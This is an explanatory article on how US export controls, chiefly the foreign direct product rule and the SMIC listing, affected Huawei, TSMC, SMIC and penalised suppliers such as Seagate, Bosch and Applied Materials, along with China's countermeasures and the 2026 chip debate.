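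TSMC depended on American equipment, so it had little choice but to stop supplying Huawei. It took no new orders from Huawei after May 15, and in July it said it did not plan to ship to Huawei after September 14. Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest customer, after Apple, and accounted for about 14 percent of its revenue in 2019. Other customers quickly took up the capacity, which limited TSMC's loss, and its revenue in Taiwan dollars rose by about a quarter in 2020.

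### What Huawei lost

Huawei briefly became the world's largest phone seller in the second quarter of 2020. In August the head of its consumer business, Richard Yu, said production of its high-end Kirin processors would stop in mid-September. Huawei had stockpiled chips, which delayed the damage, and its annual accounts show it clearly only in 2021. The figures below, in billions of yuan, are from its annual reports.

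| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 858.8 | 891.4 | 636.8 |
| Consumer business, mainly phones | 467.3 | 482.9 | 243.4 |
| Network equipment for carriers | 296.7 | 302.6 | 281.5 |

Huawei's consumer revenue halved in 2021, which accounts for almost all of the fall in its total revenue. Network sales fell by only 7 percent. Carriers buy base stations in far smaller numbers than people buy phones, so a stockpile of network chips lasts longer. The rule did the most damage to Huawei's consumer business, though its main aim may have been to weaken Huawei as a builder of 5G networks.

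Analysts estimated that Huawei's phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021. Part of the drop came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, which had been shipping more than 70 million phones a year. Huawei sold Honor in November 2020 to a group of dealers and a company backed by the Shenzhen government, saying it could not get the parts it needed. As a separate company that was not on the Entity List, Honor could again buy processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek. In August 2021 a group of House Republicans urged the Commerce Department to list Honor too.

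Huawei's profit rose in 2021, helped by such sales. The company was much smaller by then, but it could still pay for research into replacing what it had lost.

### Seagate and Bosch

The disk drive in the table comes from a real case involving Seagate. After August 2020, Seagate's two main competitors stopped supplying Huawei, while Seagate kept selling it foreign-made drives until September 2021. Seagate had considered only the equipment used in the last stage of production, but the rule covered every stage. In April 2023 BIS imposed a $300 million penalty over more than $1.1 billion worth of drives, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales.

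The German company Bosch made a more basic mistake, selling Huawei about $72 million worth of goods without licenses between September 2020 and September 2024. Most were small motion and pressure sensors for phones and similar devices. The sensors belonged to EAR99, the least restricted class of items, and Bosch made most of the models in Germany using machines from another non-American company. But those machines were a direct product of listed US technology, so Bosch still needed a license to sell the sensors to Huawei.

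The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) traces the violations to an email of August 25, 2020, in which a compliance employee in Germany advised that products with less than 25 percent American content were allowed. That is the de minimis threshold, which does not apply to the foreign direct product rule. An executive relied on the email for years. When a colleague in the United States sent detailed questions about production equipment, the executive asked to be excused, writing "I am looking for every minute I can spare the team".

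Bosch's suppliers understood the rule better than Bosch did. One supplier warned Bosch twice in September 2020. The maker of the machines asked for a signed certificate in February 2021, and Bosch signed it. In June 2023 a prospective supplier told Bosch about Seagate's penalty, but the shipments continued for another 15 months.

Bosch eventually reported itself and agreed to pay about $36 million, half the value of the sales, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The company had more than 400,000 employees, but for most of the period only one person on its American compliance team worked primarily on US export controls. The warnings make its conduct hard to excuse. Even so, the case shows how much the rule requires of foreign companies, which have to trace where their suppliers' machines came from before they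 can sell a cheap phone sensor.

### The TSMC chips in Huawei's AI processors

In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a chip made by TSMC. The chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, according to The Japan Times (2025). TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) reported that analysts put the number of matching chips at nearly 3 million. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

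TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that TSMC told the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a chip might have reached a restricted company, and later said it was cooperating with their requests. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made on 7-nanometer or more advanced processes. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, since a fine can reach twice the value of the unauthorized sales. By early December 2026 neither TSMC nor the department had announced a settlement or a penalty.

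Under footnote 1, the case depends on what TSMC knew. The chips clearly came from a factory that the rule covers, but the order came from Sophgo. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) quotes TSMC's annual report as saying that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into how customers use its chips. That is true of foundries in general, but TSMC had made an earlier Ascend processor for Huawei before the cutoff, and it had Sophgo's design. Investigators could reasonably ask whether its engineers should have noticed a resemblance.

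BIS reused the foreign direct product rule in October 2022 to control advanced AI chips bound for China, whoever the buyer was. In November 2026, it gave foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-center chip (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Foundries could no longer simply rely on a customer's specifications. Within days, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026).

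## Listing SMIC, China's response and the results

When TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020, Huawei's best remaining hope of getting its own chips made was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a partly state-owned foundry in Shanghai. Many people in the industry saw SMIC as TSMC's replacement, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson, but its technology was much less advanced. Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process, or process node, in nanometers, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. TSMC was already making 5-nanometer chips, while SMIC had only started selling 14-nanometer chips in late 2019. CGTN (2020) reported that SMIC was developing a 7-nanometer process.

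The August 2020 rule already required SMIC, like TSMC, to get a US license before supplying Huawei, but it was harder to enforce against SMIC. TSMC sold mostly to American customers, so it had strong reason to comply. SMIC was partly owned by the Chinese state, and American investigators could not freely inspect a factory in Shanghai. BIS could control the machines SMIC bought more easily than the chips it sold.

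### The case against SMIC

On September 25, 2020, BIS sent letters telling equipment suppliers that they needed licenses to ship certain items to SMIC, because of an "unacceptable risk" of military use. This was a sudden change, since earlier that year the Commerce Department had told companies applying for such licenses that they did not need them, according to The Standard's *Chips are down as US imposes curbs on SMIC*. In early December the Pentagon put SMIC on its list of alleged Chinese military companies, and on December 18 BIS added SMIC and ten affiliates to the Entity List.

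Ross based the listing on "military-civil fusion", China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces. In the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement, he did not mention Huawei but said that SMIC "perfectly illustrates the risks" of that policy. He also said the listing would stop China from using American technology to develop its own advanced technology for military use.

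SMIC said it had never done business connected with military applications (Zhang, 2020, *SMIC's Inclusion in US Trade Blacklist to Blight Its 10nm-and-Under Chip Businesses*). An analyst quoted by Fortune (2020) doubted this because Datang Telecom, a supplier to the Chinese army, was a big SMIC shareholder with a seat on its board. Datang's stake connects SMIC to a military supplier but doesn't show that SMIC made military chips.

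A Commerce official claimed to have "hard evidence" that SMIC's customers were using its chips to support the military, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). The department did not publish the evidence. The claim and SMIC's denial could both be true because, as TSMC later argued, a foundry may not know where its customers' chips end up.

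### What "uniquely required" left out

The review policy for SMIC was far milder than the one for Huawei. The presumption of denial applied only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers and below. Officials would review everything else case by case.

Another Commerce official called this "a forward-looking technology redline". The official said SMIC was still making mostly older kinds of chips and would "certainly" need an American tool to get to 10 nanometers. SMIC probably would need one, but that tool might not be *uniquely* required. An etching machine that SMIC could use for both 14- and 7-nanometer chips would fall outside the presumption of denial, even if SMIC needed it for the 7-nanometer ones.

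Michael McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio made this objection three days after the listing. In their letter to Ross, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020), they cited TSMC's public comments as showing that nearly 95 percent of the tools needed for chips below 10 nanometers could be reused from older generations. The exact figure may not apply to SMIC's factories, but the chip analyst Handel Jones also said that some 14-nanometer tools could make 7-nanometer chips, according to Taiwan News.

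The clearest example of a uniquely required item was an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints very fine circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. The rule named this technology. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government, under pressure from the Trump administration, had been withholding an export license for China since 2019. The rule's strictest licensing policy, the presumption of denial, therefore covered a machine that SMIC already could not get.

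McCaul and Rubio wanted BIS to replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing" and to raise the threshold to 16 nanometers. This would have closed the gap, but it would also have covered many tools that SMIC used for ordinary chips. American equipment makers could have lost large sales. Applied Materials alone had sold SMIC 180 tools for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. The two Republicans accused the Commerce Department of acting "for show and parochial commercial interests". The department replied that it was prepared to amend the listing, but the administration left office a month later without doing so.

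SMIC forecast no material harm to its business in the short term but a "major adverse impact" on its development of advanced chips, according to Bloomberg's *SMIC Sees Impact on Advanced Chip Research From U.S. Blacklist* (2020). Its finance chief forecast single-digit growth for 2021, according to Yicai Global's *SMIC Shares Sink as Chipmaker Says Question Mark Hangs Over Earnings Outlook* (2021), but revenue grew by 39 percent, helped by a worldwide chip shortage. BIS also approved most of the early applications to supply SMIC.

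### Foreign-made tools

None of SMIC's mainland entries in the Bureau of Industry and Security rule carries Huawei's footnote 1, so only the de minimis rule and the older foreign direct product rule applied to a Japanese or Dutch tool for SMIC. For example, a Japanese etching machine with 15 percent controlled American content would be below the threshold for China. Unless the older rule covered it, its maker could sell it to SMIC without a US license, while an American competitor would have to apply for one.

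McCaul and Rubio complained that the department was ignoring what it had learned from Huawei. They had a point, since BIS had closed this kind of gap in August 2020. But the tools made outside the United States came mostly from allies, and a Commerce official said the department was trying to persuade allied governments to adopt similar restrictions. Cooperation would cause less resentment than claiming jurisdiction over their companies, but it took much longer. Japan and the Netherlands did not tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment until 2023.

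### The penalty against Applied Materials

Applied Materials tried to keep selling to SMIC by moving some of its work to South Korea. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company partly built ion implanters in Massachusetts, sent them to South Korea with the remaining parts for assembly and testing, and then shipped them to SMIC. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties.

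The company had started planning this in spring 2020 in case of restrictions. The day after the September letter, a manager told staff "we need to go into hyper drive" on South Korea. The company also applied for licenses to ship from Massachusetts, but worried that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors if BIS delayed or refused the licenses.

BIS treated the equipment as American despite the work done in South Korea. It found 54 unlicensed shipments and two attempted ones. Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

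Each implanter in the same order also needed an enclosure and a loading system, which Applied Materials made in Asia and shipped from Singapore. Because SMIC's listing lacked the footnote, these parts were outside the EAR, and the company could legally send them to SMIC without a license.

The American foundry GlobalFoundries paid much less, $500,000, for sending 74 shipments of chip wafers to SJ Semiconductor, one of the ten affiliates (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Imposes $500,000 Mitigated Penalty Against GlobalFoundries*, 2024). GlobalFoundries had reported the violations itself.

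### Later tightening

In October 2022 BIS adopted a better rule. It required licenses for equipment going to Chinese factories that make logic chips, such as processors, at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, whatever else the equipment could be used for. The threshold was close to the one McCaul and Rubio had asked for. But the rule depends on knowing what a factory makes, which the factory can hide.

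In December 2024 BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. It also created new foreign direct product rules for equipment (Morgan Lewis, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024). One of them applies to entities marked with a new footnote 5, which BIS added to 16 Entity List entries (BIS, 2024). Reuters reported that the package also tightened restrictions on SMIC.

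### How China responded

China announced an "unreliable entity list" on May 31, 2019, two weeks after the Huawei listing. Companies on it can lose the right to trade with China or invest there. The commerce ministry published the rules in September 2020, days after Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier, but named no companies.

On January 9, 2021, three weeks after the SMIC listing, the ministry issued what lawyers call "blocking rules". The foreign direct product rule was an obvious target of these rules, which require Chinese companies to report foreign laws that stop them from doing normal business with a third country. The ministry can then order companies not to comply with such a law, and a Chinese company harmed by someone else's compliance can sue.

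Yet the ministry issued no such order in the first four years. One likely reason is that an order would have forced companies to choose between breaking Chinese law and losing American technology, and China needed many of those companies.

The unreliable entity list also stayed empty until February 2023, when the ministry added Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary over arms sales to Taiwan. These companies sold little in China. The measures that hurt American technology companies mostly came later, and several used other powers:

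- In May 2023 China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, saying its products had failed a security review.
- In February 2025 the commerce ministry put Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, on the unreliable entity list. It banned Illumina from exporting sequencers to China the following month.
- In September 2025 the internet regulator barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Gains Path to Ship Older H200 AI Chips to China*.

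In October 2025 the ministry also put TechInsights, the firm that had found TSMC's chip in a Huawei processor, on the list.

That month China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need a Chinese license for some products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology or containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Other countries depended on China for these metals, which are used in magnets and electronics. In November China suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce with Trump.

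China was already supporting its chipmakers before the Huawei listing, through a national investment fund set up in 2014. It added a second fund, of about 204 billion yuan, in October 2019. On May 15, 2020, the day BIS announced the rule on Huawei's chips, SMIC said state-backed funds would put $2.25 billion into its most advanced plant in Shanghai. Seven months later, BIS listed the subsidiary that runs the plant. In August 2020 China offered makers of 28-nanometer or more advanced chips an exemption from corporate income tax for up to ten years, and in 2024 it created a third fund, of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

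### SMIC's progress since the listing

SMIC was making chips below the 10-nanometer threshold within a year of the listing. TechInsights found a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine that had been on sale since July 2021. In August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer HiSilicon processor that SMIC made. Raimondo later said there was no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale".

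This did not require extreme ultraviolet machines, because a foundry can print finer patterns with older lithography machines by exposing the same layer several times. The extra steps take time and cause more defects, so fewer of the finished chips work. SMIC may also have already had much of what it needed when BIS listed it, as the law firm Dorsey (2021) suggested at the time.

In December 2025 TechInsights examined the processor in a newer Huawei phone, the Mate 80 Pro Max. It found that SMIC had made the chip with a process called N+3, which was more advanced than SMIC's 7-nanometer process but much less advanced than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung. The table compares when each generation first appeared.

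| Generation | TSMC, volume production | SMIC, first known product or production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | Late 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 | About 3 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | Not matched by late 2025, though N+3 was closer | More than 5 years |

The listing did not stop SMIC from reaching 7 nanometers. Going by these dates, it did not widen SMIC's gap with TSMC at first either, though the dates understate that gap. TSMC was making 7-nanometer phone chips by the million in 2018, while SMIC's first 7-nanometer chip was for a niche product. The gap grew after 7 nanometers, where making chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography becomes much harder. TSMC began producing 2-nanometer chips in late 2025.

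Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is harder to establish because SMIC does not publish it. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its latest AI processors was close to 40 percent, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. Those figures do not show the yield of SMIC's later process.

In March 2024 Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said SMIC had "potentially" broken US law by making the Mate 60 processor. But punishing SMIC would have been difficult, because it was already on the Entity List and a fine would have been hard to collect.

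### Huawei's recovery and its AI chips

Huawei's revenue was 880.9 billion yuan in 2025, Ganglani reports. This was 38 percent above the 2021 low and about 1 percent below the 2020 peak, before adjusting for inflation. The phone business had not recovered as fully. Consumer revenue was 339 billion yuan in 2024, against 483 billion in 2020, though the earlier figure includes Honor.

AI processors have become more important to the dispute than phones. Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's, but Huawei cannot make enough of them. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even in mainland China and so had no plan for a full expansion abroad.

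Estimates of how far Huawei is behind Nvidia depend on what is counted. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated that Huawei's total output of AI computing power was about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would be 4 percent in 2026. His measure is better than a chip count because it accounts for Nvidia's chips being faster. Some of Huawei's output relied on the chips that TSMC had made for Sophgo, so the total overstates what China could manufacture by itself.

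In December 2025, Trump agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chip. The H200 was at least a generation ahead of China's best technology, though it was not Nvidia's best chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025).

### Did the controls hold China back or push it forward?

American politicians were still arguing about this in January 2026. *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (Butler, 2026) reports that some feared what Beijing would do with advanced chips, while others thought restrictions would only force Chinese industry to innovate. Chinese state media also make the second argument. The headline of Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) says that American pressure could speed up the shift to domestic chips. The argument may be right even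 though a state newspaper has an obvious interest in convincing Washington that controls are useless.

China was already trying to replace American chips before 2019, so the controls cannot have caused the whole effort. Their clearest effect was to give SMIC a rich and technically skilled customer, which subsidies alone had not done. Huawei had to work with SMIC once it could no longer use TSMC.

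Refusing to sell China chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, but refusing to sell it manufacturing equipment makes it harder for them to serve those customers. China is also trying to replace the equipment, but ASML and its suppliers took decades to develop an extreme ultraviolet machine. Huawei has more orders for AI chips than it can fill, partly because Nvidia's sales to China have been restricted and partly because SMIC lacks the best tools.

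The controls probably both held China back and encouraged its companies to develop their own technology, and which effect looks larger depends on the period considered. Up to 2026, the evidence better supports the view that they held China back in advanced chips, because Huawei's output was so much smaller than Nvidia's. If Chinese companies learn to make competitive chipmaking tools in the 2030s, the early loss of American suppliers may seem to have helped them.

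### Ross's view in 2026

Ross still favors restrictions. On December 2, 2026, he warned that loosening them would have severe consequences and called China "relentless" in its push to dominate (Bennett, *US could face 'severe' consequences in China's 'relentless' push for chip dominance*, 2026). The second Trump administration had loosened restrictions on some chips. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed sales of the H200 and similar chips case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

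Ross's warning makes sense only if China still needs American chips, and Huawei's shortage suggests that it does. But his SMIC listing restricted tools for making chips, while the argument in 2026 was mostly about selling finished ones. Restricting finished chips is more likely to help Chinese competitors, because Huawei can sell to the Chinese customers who can't buy Nvidia's H200. Ross would have to argue that what China could do with the chips is worse than the help Huawei gets when Nvidia can't sell them there.
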